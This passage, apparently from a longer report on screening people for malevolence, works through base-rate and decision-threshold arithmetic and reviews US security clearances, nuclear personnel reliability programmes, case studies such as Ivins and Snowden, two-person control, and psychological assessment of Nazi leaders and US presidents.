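The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen employees in sensitive posts for spies and other security risks, and asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the evidence. The council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), presents a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

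| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to reduce false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the first threshold, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but most of the spies pass. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

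The National Research Council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should be grounds only for a detailed investigation, not for action against the employee. Doctors who screen for disease with an imperfect test can often follow it with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph or for tests of malevolence.

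The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining the polygraph with other methods but found no serious research on doing so. It also cited evidence that when others believe they are guilty, truthful people may react the way liars are expected to. An official who knows he failed the first test may therefore do worse on the second, so assessors should avoid telling candidates their results between tests.

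The council also thought that polygraph screening might deter leaks and prompt confessions, because employees believe it works. This argument is weaker for a malevolence screen, because people cannot choose to stop being callous before a test in the way they can choose not to leak secrets. Deterrence could at most discourage some callous people from applying.

The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the programme later shrank from covering more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes each flag more trustworthy only if spies are more common among the people still tested.

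### A shortlist of 12

Suppose a board is choosing a chief executive from a shortlist of 12, each with a 10 per cent chance of being malevolent, and uses the same test as was used on the officials. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of 100 applicants, so the positive predictive value is again 47 per cent. On average, the test will flag about one malevolent candidate and one other. The board can spend weeks investigating two people, whereas a government with 114 flagged officials might spend only an afternoon on each.

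The 10 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the base rate on such shortlists. Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders but don't estimate by how much. Earlier rounds of selection may have removed the most obvious cases, which would lower the figure, or favoured people who are good at self-promotion, which would raise it. The meaning of a flag or a pass depends heavily on the true figure.

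| Base rate on the shortlist | Chance that a flagged candidate is malevolent | Chance that a cleared candidate is malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

If an assessor tells the board that a candidate is "47 per cent likely to be malevolent", that figure mostly reflects the assessor's own guess about the base rate. It would be more honest to give the range of 7 to 67 per cent and explain why it is so wide.

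Averages are also a poor guide to the result for a list of only 12 people. Even at a base rate of 10 per cent, there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody on the list is malevolent, in which case every flag is a mistake. The board can't tell from the results whether this has happened, because a test with 90 per cent specificity has a 72 per cent chance of flagging at least one person when nobody is malevolent.

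### What each mistake costs

Setting a cut-off means deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other. Call the cost of rejecting a candidate who is not malevolent C_FP (for false positive) and the cost of accepting one who is malevolent C_FN (for false negative). If a candidate has probability *p* of being malevolent, accepting costs *p* × C_FN on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The board should reject the candidate when accepting costs more:

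*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Rearranging this gives the decision rule:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the board should reject anyone more than 50 per cent likely to be malevolent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The table shows the rule applied to the 1,000 officials. A flagged official has a 14 per cent chance of being malevolent, and a cleared one has a chance of about 0.45 per cent.

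| How much worse a wrong acceptance is | Reject above | Flagged official | Cleared official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Accept | Accept |
| 9 times | 10% | Reject | Accept |
| 99 times | 1% | Reject | Accept |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Reject | Reject |

In the top and bottom rows, the government would make the same decision whatever the test result. The result affects the decision only if a wrong acceptance is between about 6 and 220 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

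Doctors already make this trade-off. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, doctors examine a woman further if her probability of breast cancer is above 5 per cent. This catches 80 of every 100 cancers but also flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent catches 95 of every 100 cancers but flags 50 of every 100 women without cancer. Under the decision rule, the 5 per cent threshold is right if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2 per cent threshold is right if it is 49 times as bad. Such low thresholds are tolerable because the next step is another scan or a biopsy, whereas a 2 per cent probability would not justify removing a breast.

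A cut-off printed in a test manual implies a judgement of this kind even if the publisher never discusses it. Scurich and colleagues start with a simple method that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Their fuller formula also accounts for the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. By that formula, the simple method gives the right cut-off at a base rate of 2 per cent only if a wrong acceptance is 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and at 10 per cent only if it is 9 times as bad. An employer who copies a cut-off set by the simple method accepts such a ratio, probably without knowing it.

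A board can set a cut-off without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is by fixing the share of malevolent candidates it is willing to miss, but a low share means wrongly flagging many other candidates. With a test that has a *d′* of 1, a board that will miss no more than one in ten malevolent candidates will wrongly flag about 60 per cent of the others, rising to about 90 per cent if it will miss no more than one in a hundred.

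### Enormous stakes and the next candidate

If accepting a malevolent head of government seems a million times worse than rejecting a decent one, the decision rule rejects anyone whose probability of being malevolent is above about one in a million. No existing test could bring anyone's probability that low, so the rule would exclude every candidate, even the most trustworthy.

Part of the trouble is that people tend to set C_FN to the harm from the worst imaginable outcome. Most malevolent leaders don't start a nuclear war, so the right figure is the average harm that a malevolent leader adds. As explained earlier, no dataset exists for estimating it. Enormous stakes also make wrong rejections more harmful. A party that wrongly rejects a calm and competent leader might get a well-meaning but incompetent one who starts a nuclear war by accident.

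The rule also leaves out what happens after a rejection. Someone else usually gets the job, and rejecting a candidate helps only if the replacement is less risky. Call the replacement's probability of malevolence *q*, the extra harm expected from a malevolent person in the post *H*, and the loss from the replacement being less able in other ways *L*. Rejecting the first candidate prevents harm of (*p* − *q*) × *H* on average and costs *L*, so the board should do it when:

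*p* − *q* > *L* / *H*

As *H* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the board should give ability less and less weight and choose whichever candidate is least likely to be malevolent. This rule is demanding, but unlike the first rule, it still lets the board appoint someone.

Suppose the first candidate has a 14 per cent chance of being malevolent. Rejection lowers the risk by 12 percentage points if the replacement is an ordinary colleague with a 2 per cent chance, but raises it by 11 points if the replacement is a loyal deputy chosen by a ruthless faction, with a 25 per cent chance. A board should therefore use the same methods to assess the likely replacement before it rejects anyone. It could also leave the post empty for a while or divide the post's powers among several people, though a country can't easily do without a head of government.

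### Exclusion, inquiry or restricted powers

A board need not reject every candidate it flags. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, proposed that doctors use two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and orders a test if it is in between, because the result could change the decision. A board could use the same scheme to clear, exclude or investigate candidates.

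Automatic exclusion is consistent, and it prevents a charming candidate from persuading the board to ignore the result. Among the 1,000 officials, though, it would end the careers of 98 harmless people to stop 16 malevolent ones. Even on the shortlist, a flagged candidate is about as likely to be harmless as malevolent. Exclusion on a single test result is hard to defend unless candidates are plentiful and almost equally good, so that a wrong rejection does the employer little harm. It may still do the rejected person a great deal of harm, especially if the reason leaks.

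Further inquiry does much less harm to people who are wrongly flagged, so it can start at a much lower probability that someone is dangerous. Its main drawback is the time it takes. If each inquiry takes 40 hours, investigating 114 officials would occupy one investigator for more than two years, while investigating two candidates would take two weeks. The inquiry also has to bring in new evidence, such as interviews with former subordinates. The panel should write down beforehand what evidence would clear someone, so that a persuasive candidate can't clear himself with explanations alone.

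The board could also appoint a flagged candidate with restricted powers. For example, a new chief executive might need the board's approval to dismiss safety staff or auditors during the first two years. In the rule above, this lowers *H*, the harm the person could do, but not the probability of malevolence. This option suits cases where the evidence is ambiguous and the candidate is unusually able. But a manipulative chief executive may weaken the restrictions, for instance by getting friends appointed to the board. Restricting only people who fail the test also leaves malevolent candidates who pass it with full powers. Applying the same limits to everyone who holds the post would cover them too and require no test, but it would slow down many trustworthy people.

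### What a pass is worth

In the main example, passing reduces an official's probability of malevolence from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. This improvement depends on the sensitivity being 80 per cent. In the earlier example of faked questionnaire answers, sensitivity fell to 16 per cent, with specificity at 93 per cent. A certificate from that test would look just as impressive, but passing would reduce the probability only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

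The National Research Council worried more about overconfidence among security officials than it valued the polygraph's power to deter. The committee's chairman, Stephen Fienberg, warned that overconfidence might lead agencies to neglect other precautions, such as periodic security reviews, CBS News reported. A company board could likewise stop reading staff complaints once its chief executive has passed the test. Suppose that relaxed oversight makes a malevolent chief executive twice as likely to do serious harm. The company would still be safer with the good test than with no test, but using the test that candidates can fake would make the danger about 80 per cent higher than not testing at all.

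The board's choice among the candidates who pass can also raise the risk. On the shortlist of 12, a cleared candidate has a 2.4 per cent chance of being malevolent. If malevolent candidates who pass are three times as likely to be chosen as other candidates, perhaps because they interview very well, the chance that the person chosen is malevolent rises to about 7 per cent, not far below the 10 per cent chance before screening.

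Random checks on people who pass would offer some protection. Scurich and colleagues describe how the US agency responsible for airport security avoids a fixed cut-off when it selects passengers for quicker screening. A passenger with a reassuring risk score is more likely to be selected but isn't guaranteed it, which makes the system harder for an attacker to exploit. An employer could similarly pick one in ten passing candidates at random and investigate them as thoroughly as those who fail. Candidates would know that faking their answers to the questionnaire might not be enough, and over the years the employer would learn something about how many malevolent people its test misses.

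## Vetting staff before and after appointment: security clearances and nuclear reliability programmes

Governments fill many of their most dangerous posts by investigating candidates instead of relying on one test. The United States vets most people who need access to its secrets, and those who work with nuclear weapons also undergo medical checks and regular reviews while they hold the job. Decades of experience with these programmes give some idea of what an employer can learn about its staff and what it tends to miss, although nobody designed them to find malevolent people.

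### From questionnaire to clearance

An applicant for a security clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some aspects of mental health. Deliberately lying on it is a crime. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For the highest clearances they also interview the applicant and people who know him, such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. They ask these people to suggest others who know him, which helps them find people he did not choose.

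An official called an adjudicator then judges the file. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common rules for all US agencies, list 13 areas of concern.

| Subject | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities |
| Debt and unexplained wealth | Financial considerations |
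| Character and mental health | Personal conduct, psychological conditions |
| Alcohol and drugs | Alcohol consumption, drug involvement |
| Crime and sexual behaviour | Criminal conduct, sexual behaviour |
| Care with secrets and computers | Handling protected information, use of information technology |

Two of the 13 guidelines deal directly with character. The guideline on personal conduct covers dishonesty, rule-breaking and disruptive or violent behaviour. The one on psychological conditions is closest to the dark traits, since its warning signs include manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behaviour and chronic lying. An adjudicator can act on these signs without a diagnosis, but should consult a mental health professional. The list also includes suicidal and paranoid behaviour, and the stated concern throughout is impaired judgement, reliability or trustworthiness. Callousness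 is not on the list, so an adjudicator has little basis for objecting to an applicant who is indifferent to other people's suffering but pays his debts and keeps secrets.

Adjudicators weigh everything in the file together, good and bad, which the guidelines call the whole-person concept. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. Suppose one applicant owes $40,000 after a divorce and is repaying it, while another owes $4,000 and left it off the form. The second may be more likely to be refused, because he concealed the debt. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal. An agency can also grant a clearance with a warning, or make an exception and add safeguards.

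The rules require adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This treats a wrong acceptance as much worse than a wrong rejection, but the rules don't specify how many times worse. They also forbid adverse action based only on an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart, which is sensible given the polygraph's error rates.

A 1995 executive order gives refused applicants the right to written reasons, to the documents behind the decision as far as security allows, and to a lawyer at their own expense. They can reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, though courts seldom review the merits of the decision.

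### Continuous vetting

Agencies used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Someone arrested a month after a review could keep access for years if he told nobody. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new information about everyone with a clearance. When a search produces an alert, an analyst checks that it concerns the right person and decides whether to investigate. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, more than three million people.

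These searches find only events that someone has recorded, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. For everything else, agencies depend on people to report it. A separate directive, listed in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*, requires people with clearances to report certain events in their own lives and some worrying conduct by colleagues. They don't always do so. Jack Teixeira, an airman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023 and later pleaded guilty. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors had known of up to four suspicious incidents and had not fully reported them.

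### The two nuclear programmes

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers military staff who work with nuclear weapons. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, described its initial screening as a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. Interviewers explained the programme to candidates but did not assess their emotional stability. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, had recommended adding this assessment, standardised psychological tests and a physician's examination for every candidate, but the department had adopted none of these.

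The department has revised its rules several times since, but a certifying official, usually a commander, still decides who is reliable after reviewing medical and personnel records and interviewing the candidate. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must then report anything that might make the person unreliable, and the official can suspend or remove that person.

The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, merged two older schemes into its Human Reliability Program in 2004. The rules, published in the eCFR as *Human Reliability Program*, cover people with access to nuclear explosives or to large quantities of weapons-usable material, and some others who could do comparable damage. Before adding a post because its holder could do comparable damage, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make adding it unnecessary, and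 adopt those controls if practicable.

Each person needs a high-level clearance and four reviews a year:

- The supervisor reports any concerns from personal knowledge. The rules list examples, including deceit, threats, heavy drinking, money trouble, hostility towards colleagues and marked changes in behaviour.
- A physician and a psychologist assess the person's health. New candidates take a written psychological test and have an interview. The interview is then repeated every year and the test every third year.
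- A manager reviews the other results together with the drug and alcohol tests. Random tests for both take place at least once a year, and anyone who fails to appear within two hours of being told counts as having refused.
- A security specialist goes through the personnel security file.

Staff must also report their own problems and those of colleagues, including any condition that needs medication. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the programme's medical staff in person before resuming normal duties.

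A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately stop that person's nuclear work, block their access to the material and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. Under the rules, this is a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay. Managers then reinstate the person, require treatment or another remedy, or begin revoking certification. Someone who loses certification can ask for reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge, but must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary.

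Temporary removal is the feature most worth copying in a malevolence screen, because a supervisor is more likely to act on an early suspicion if doing so doesn't end a colleague's career. However, the programme defines reliability as the ability to follow security and safety rules, so a cruel engineer who follows every rule counts as reliable unless his cruelty shows up as hostility at work.

The rules may become temporary. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set several regulations, including this one, to expire after five years unless the department renewed them. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the measure on 9 July after objections, but an identical proposal is still pending.

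### Who loses certification

Abrams obtained the Defense Department's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. In 1975, the department removed 5,128 of the 119,625 people in its programme, or 4.3 per cent. In 1990 it removed 1,900 of 66,510, or 2.9 per cent. Over the whole period it removed 66,133 people, for these reasons:

| Reason | Number removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
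| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The table does not show how many of these people were callous. The second row combines character with physical and mental illness, and a manipulative officer who impressed his commander would not appear in any row. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug tests and zero-tolerance policy the military introduced in 1981. The programme therefore seems to have worked best where it had a laboratory test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the person.

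The 1990 figure counts removals over a year, so it does not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. If each person went unnoticed for six months on average, about 950 of them would have been in post on a typical day, rising to 3,800 if it took two years. Some of those removed for a poor attitude were probably stable, and nobody knows how many unstable people the department never found.

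### Whether the programmes work

No one has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority. Abrams's annual totals add up to about 1.6 million years of service by certified staff between 1975 and 1990 alone. This record doesn't show that screening prevented anything, because locks, codes and guards may have stopped every attempt, or hardly anyone may have wanted to try. According to Abrams, Britain did not screen its nuclear personnel beyond the ordinary checks on military fitness, and it has had no unauthorised nuclear explosion either. The comparison is weak because Britain has far fewer weapons, but it is a reason not to attribute the American record to screening alone.

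Auditors can check whether supervisors completed their reviews and how quickly they removed people. They can't tell how many disasters the programme prevented. They also can't tell how many of the people removed were harmless, because those people no longer have the access they might have misused.

Auditors could measure how many reportable incidents a nuclear reliability programme misses. Suppose they pick 500 certified people at random, search outside records and find 20 arrests or psychiatric emergencies that someone should have reported to the certifying official. If only 12 were reported, the reporting system caught 60 per cent of them. Such an audit would show whether the people running the programme get the information they need, but not how many dangerous people it stops.

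Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State suggest that people sometimes don't report warning signs in their colleagues. Abrams describes four cases in 12 months involving men certified under the nuclear reliability programme. An 18-year-old marine shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be a reincarnated soldier, but nobody had reported this behaviour. A technician whose job included helping to fire a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple. Police arrested a former submarine group commander after a double stabbing. According to the official account, another missile technician killed two crewmates, a shop clerk and then himself in January 1990, though a lawyer for his family disputed this. Navy investigators found that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had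 never heard about any of this.

The four cases at one base show how much the programme depended on young servicemen informing on one another, though they are too few to establish a failure rate for a programme of more than 70,000 people. The same weakness appeared in 2014, when the Air Force suspended 92 missile officers in Montana who had either cheated in proficiency tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet.

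### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The Justice Department eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He died in 2008 of an apparently deliberate overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him. No court tried him, so the accusation remains unproven.

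In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised a panel of experts to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. CBS News reports that the nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials, and that the chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation. In its report, which became public in March 2011, the panel concluded that Ivins should never have had a clearance or worked with dangerous germs.

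The warning signs began before the Army hired Ivins in 1980. According to press coverage cited in emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post critical of the panel, the report said that Ivins was obsessed with a student sorority and burgled two of its houses in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It also said that he stole a laboratory notebook that a former member, Nancy Haigwood, needed for her doctorate, and vandalised her home. He later told therapists about break-ins. In 2000 he reportedly told a counsellor that he had mixed poison and taken it with him to watch a young woman play football.

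Police apparently never charged him over the break-ins, so a search for convictions would have found nothing. But Good Morning America's *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's finding that evidence of disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who had pursued it. The managers who hired him had not asked for the records. He was also good at keeping the parts of his life separate. The Arizona Daily Star reports that he did so even with his therapists, so each may have known only part of his history.

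The panel made 14 recommendations. According to The Washington Times (2011), they included examining employees' medical records more closely, making consent to release those records a condition of clearance, and training investigators to recognise warning signs. But Ivins presumably expected the therapists he confided in to keep his secrets. If staff know that their employer will read their records, some will tell therapists less and others will avoid treatment, so future warning signs may never be recorded. The clearance guidelines are meant to limit this harm by forbidding any negative inference from counselling alone.

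The report is weaker as evidence that Ivins sent the letters. The panel wrote that he was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings", and The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* objected to using a profile in this way. The panel's members knew whom the FBI blamed before they opened his file, which risks hindsight bias. A separate National Research Council review examined the FBI's laboratory science but not the behavioural evidence, and found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

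People designing a screen can learn from the case whether or not he posted the letters, because burglary and the theft of a colleague's research are good reasons to keep someone away from anthrax. The useful warnings were specific acts. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to build a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists.

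### Edward Snowden's background check

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many classified documents about surveillance. He had previously worked for the CIA. A private company, USIS, had carried out a routine reinvestigation of him in 2011.

A federal review, which the Wall Street Journal described that August, found the reinvestigation inadequate. The investigators had not properly checked his work for the CIA or his account of an earlier security violation, and they had not looked closely into a trip to India that he had failed to report. Only his mother and his girlfriend gave them significant information about him. The New York Times later reported that a CIA supervisor had put a critical note in his file in 2009 and that it never reached the NSA. The CIA denied having suspected him of trying to break into classified files.

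The government paid USIS for completed investigations, which gave the company a financial reason to hurry. In a civil case, the Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had passed off about 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete, roughly 40 per cent of its total. USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million it said the government owed it, and no court ruled on the allegation. An employer that pays vetting firms per investigation should therefore repeat a random sample of their investigations itself.

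Even a thorough check might have cleared Snowden. The government charged him with espionage and theft, but he says he acted on principle, to expose unlawful surveillance, and a test for callousness is not meant to detect that motive. Questions about loyalty might not have helped either, since he could sincerely have said that he was loyal to the constitution. The NSA added a safeguard that did not depend on judging motives. Within weeks of the leaks, its director, Keith Alexander, announced that system administrators would need a second person to copy sensitive data, which they could previously do alone.

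### Two-person control

Under two-person control, nobody may be alone with a weapon or perform a critical step alone. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an American missile launch centre, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all. Abrams explains that a launch also needs officers in a second centre, four people in all, and that any other centre in the squadron can send a signal to block it.

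This protection doesn't require anyone to judge character. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would launch a missile without orders. If officers decide independently, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would do it is one in a million. Screening would have to be extremely accurate to reduce the risk that much. The rule also protects against fanatics, blackmail victims and people having a breakdown, who may not score high on a test for dark traits. It might have helped in the anthrax case, since investigators said that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

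Two-person control offers less protection when the two officers influence each other. Dumas (2001) argues that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not in itself protect against error, illness or malevolence. If one officer in ten would go along with a determined colleague, the chance that both would act dangerously is about one in 5,000, rather than the one in a million expected if they acted independently, because either could be the determined one. Rank adds to the risk because a junior officer may assume that his superior has good reasons. In 1991, Abrams noted that American missile submarines lacked the coded locks fitted to other weapons, so the captain and several officers could physically launch without outside permission. Screening and two-person control therefore support each other, since screening makes it less likely that both people are dangerous.

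Two-person control suits acts that people can divide and observe, such as turning keys or copying files. It is harder to apply to a chief executive who bullies critics into leaving, because the harm is spread over hundreds of ordinary decisions. It also offers little protection if the second person's job is to obey the first.

### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In late 1973, during the Watergate scandal, he was training to launch nuclear missiles. The course taught officers how to confirm that a launch order was authentic. Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

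The Air Force took Hering off the course. He asked for other duties, but in 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer to his question. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. His Air Force career ended, and he later worked as a truck driver.

The Air Force had a serious argument against having launch officers check the president's state of mind. An officer underground has minutes to act and no way to make that judgement. If every crew made its own assessment, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and a crew could refuse a justified order because of a rumour. But this argument applies only to launch officers, so it does not explain why nobody else makes the check.

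The codes confirm who gave the order, and the second officer confirms that the first is following procedure, but neither check tests the judgement behind the order. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Advisers can object, and officers may refuse a clearly illegal order, but no official has a formal veto. The clearance guidelines do not cover the president, the vice-president, members of Congress or presidentially appointed federal judges. A technician who services a warhead can lose access for heavy drinking, but no equivalent rule applies to the president.

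Officials have occasionally improvised checks on the president. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that during Richard Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He probably lacked the authority to insist on this, and the arrangement depended on his own judgement being sound. Some members of Congress have proposed a law that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The law would involve other people in the decision without requiring anyone to assess the president's mental state, but it would not cover retaliation, and Congress has not passed it.

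## Assessing political leaders who have not agreed to be tested

Most countries have no way to make candidates for president or prime minister take an assessment, as a board can when hiring a chief executive. People who want to judge a politician's character therefore usually work from speeches, biographies and conduct, a practice psychologists call at-a-distance assessment. Testing leaders in person does not guarantee a clear answer, since two Americans who tested the leaders of Nazi Germany disagreed about what they had found.

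### The Nuremberg inkblots

In 1945, the surviving Nazi leaders were in prison at Nuremberg awaiting trial. Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, and Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist, gave 21 of them the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Expert scorers consider both what people see and how they form the image, such as from the whole blot or one detail. Kelley knew the test well but spoke no German, while Gilbert spoke German but hardly knew the test. In Najafi and Zillmer's interview *Bats and Dancing Bears*, the neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer explains that the court neither ordered the tests nor used the results. Kelley and Gilbert wanted to publish work on the Nazi personality. The prisoners enjoyed the tests, partly because they were bored and hoped to prove themselves superior.

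In his lecture *Anatomy of Malice*, the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013) describes how Gilbert and Kelley disagreed about the defendants. Both considered them sane as a group, but Gilbert thought they were narcissistic psychopaths. Kelley thought that strong, self-centred men without a conscience, such as the air force chief Hermann Göring, were not rare and could be found running large organisations in America. Their feelings may have influenced their judgments. Kelley grew close to Göring and carried letters to his wife, whereas Gilbert loathed the defendants. According to The Paris Review, the results seemed to show that a leading Nazi could be sane and unusually well adjusted, which Gilbert refused to accept.

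Göring's vanity was obvious without an inkblot test. He offered Kelley one of his rings as a present, and when Kelley declined it, Göring offered his own signed photograph, which he called more valuable.

In 1947, Molly Harrower, a leading Rorschach expert, asked independent specialists to analyse the records, but they all declined. In 1975, Florence Miale and Michael Selzer published an analysis describing the defendants as a homogeneous group of warped psychopaths. They knew whose records they were reading. Harrower doubted their conclusion, and in 1976 she gave ten experts coded records from the war criminals, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients.

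She first asked the experts to group the records in the way that made most sense to them. They grouped them by how well the people seemed to function, mixing Nazis, ministers and patients together. She then sorted the records into their true groups and asked the experts to identify each group from a list of possibilities. Different experts took the Nazis for clergy, ordinary middle-class people or superior adults in prominent positions. Some took the psychiatric patients for political assassins. An article in Discover reports that the experts did no better than chance at picking out the war criminals.

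Harrower's result is good evidence against a distinctive Nazi personality that experts can detect from inkblot responses, and it suggests that Miale and Selzer found depravity because they expected it. It does not show that the defendants were free of dark traits. The experts also failed to recognise the clergy and the patients, so the test itself may be at fault. To check this, Harrower would have needed to include people already known to be very callous and see whether the experts could identify them. Dimsdale adds that the group was small and varied, that prison and defeat may have affected the answers, and that testing camp guards might have revealed more than testing cabinet ministers.

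Later researchers drew different conclusions from the same records. In 1978, Barry Ritzler suggested that the leaders had answered like "successful psychopaths", opportunistic but not impulsive or sadistic. *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, a 1989 reanalysis, criticised earlier researchers for reading too much into the records and for missing real differences between the men.

### Profiles written for governments

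In 1943, America's wartime intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services, commissioned a profile of Hitler from the psychoanalyst Walter Langer. Langer and his colleagues interviewed people who had known Hitler and collected more than a thousand pages of published and unpublished material. They considered several ways Hitler's career might end and judged suicide the most plausible, and Hitler shot himself two years later.

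The forecast made the profile famous, but it is only one correct prediction, and a dictator losing a world war has few options. Langer also described Hitler's sexual habits, based partly on the accounts of men who had fallen out with him, and many historians doubt those passages. A reader in 1943 could not have told which parts of the profile to trust.

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, founded a unit at the CIA that profiled foreign leaders. Its profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat helped President Carter prepare for the Camp David peace talks in 1978. In December 1990, after leaving the agency, Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein was dangerous but not irrational, and might withdraw from Kuwait if he believed he could keep his power and reputation. Iraqi forces stayed until an American-led coalition drove them out. A forecast that depends on a leader's beliefs is hard to prove wrong,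 and this outcome doesn't refute Post's, because Saddam may never have believed he could withdraw safely.

Both profiles were meant to help a government deal with someone already in power. Negotiators can find a profile useful even if half of it is wrong, because they can change their approach as they learn more. Someone deciding whether to bar a candidate needs to know the error rate, but outsiders cannot calculate it because governments keep most of their profiles secret.

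### Historians rate the presidents

Trait ratings are more systematic, because every rater answers the same questions. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, used ratings of all 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. The raters were 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who had completed a 596-item questionnaire about the presidents they knew best, describing each man as he was in the five years before he took office. Lilienfeld and colleagues estimated psychopathic traits from 240 of the items, which covered normal personality, so the raters did not know their answers would be used to measure psychopathy.

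The table shows how closely pairs of raters agreed (as a correlation) and how many standard deviations the presidents' average was above that of a general sample.

| Trait | Agreement | Presidents' average | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | .56 | 0.42 higher | Better ratings for leadership, persuasion and handling crises |
| Impulsive antisociality | .34 | 0.06 higher | More impeachment resolutions and tolerance of unethical subordinates |
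| Factor 1 (callousness and manipulation) | .31 | 0.74 higher | More landslide victories; almost no link with rated performance |
| Factor 2 (impulsive, antisocial lifestyle) | .42 | 0.13 higher | Lower rated integrity, more impeachment resolutions |

Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on boldness and William Howard Taft lowest. Boldness explained only about 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in most of the performance ratings it was linked to. Lilienfeld and colleagues stress that their findings do not mean psychopathic people make good presidents.

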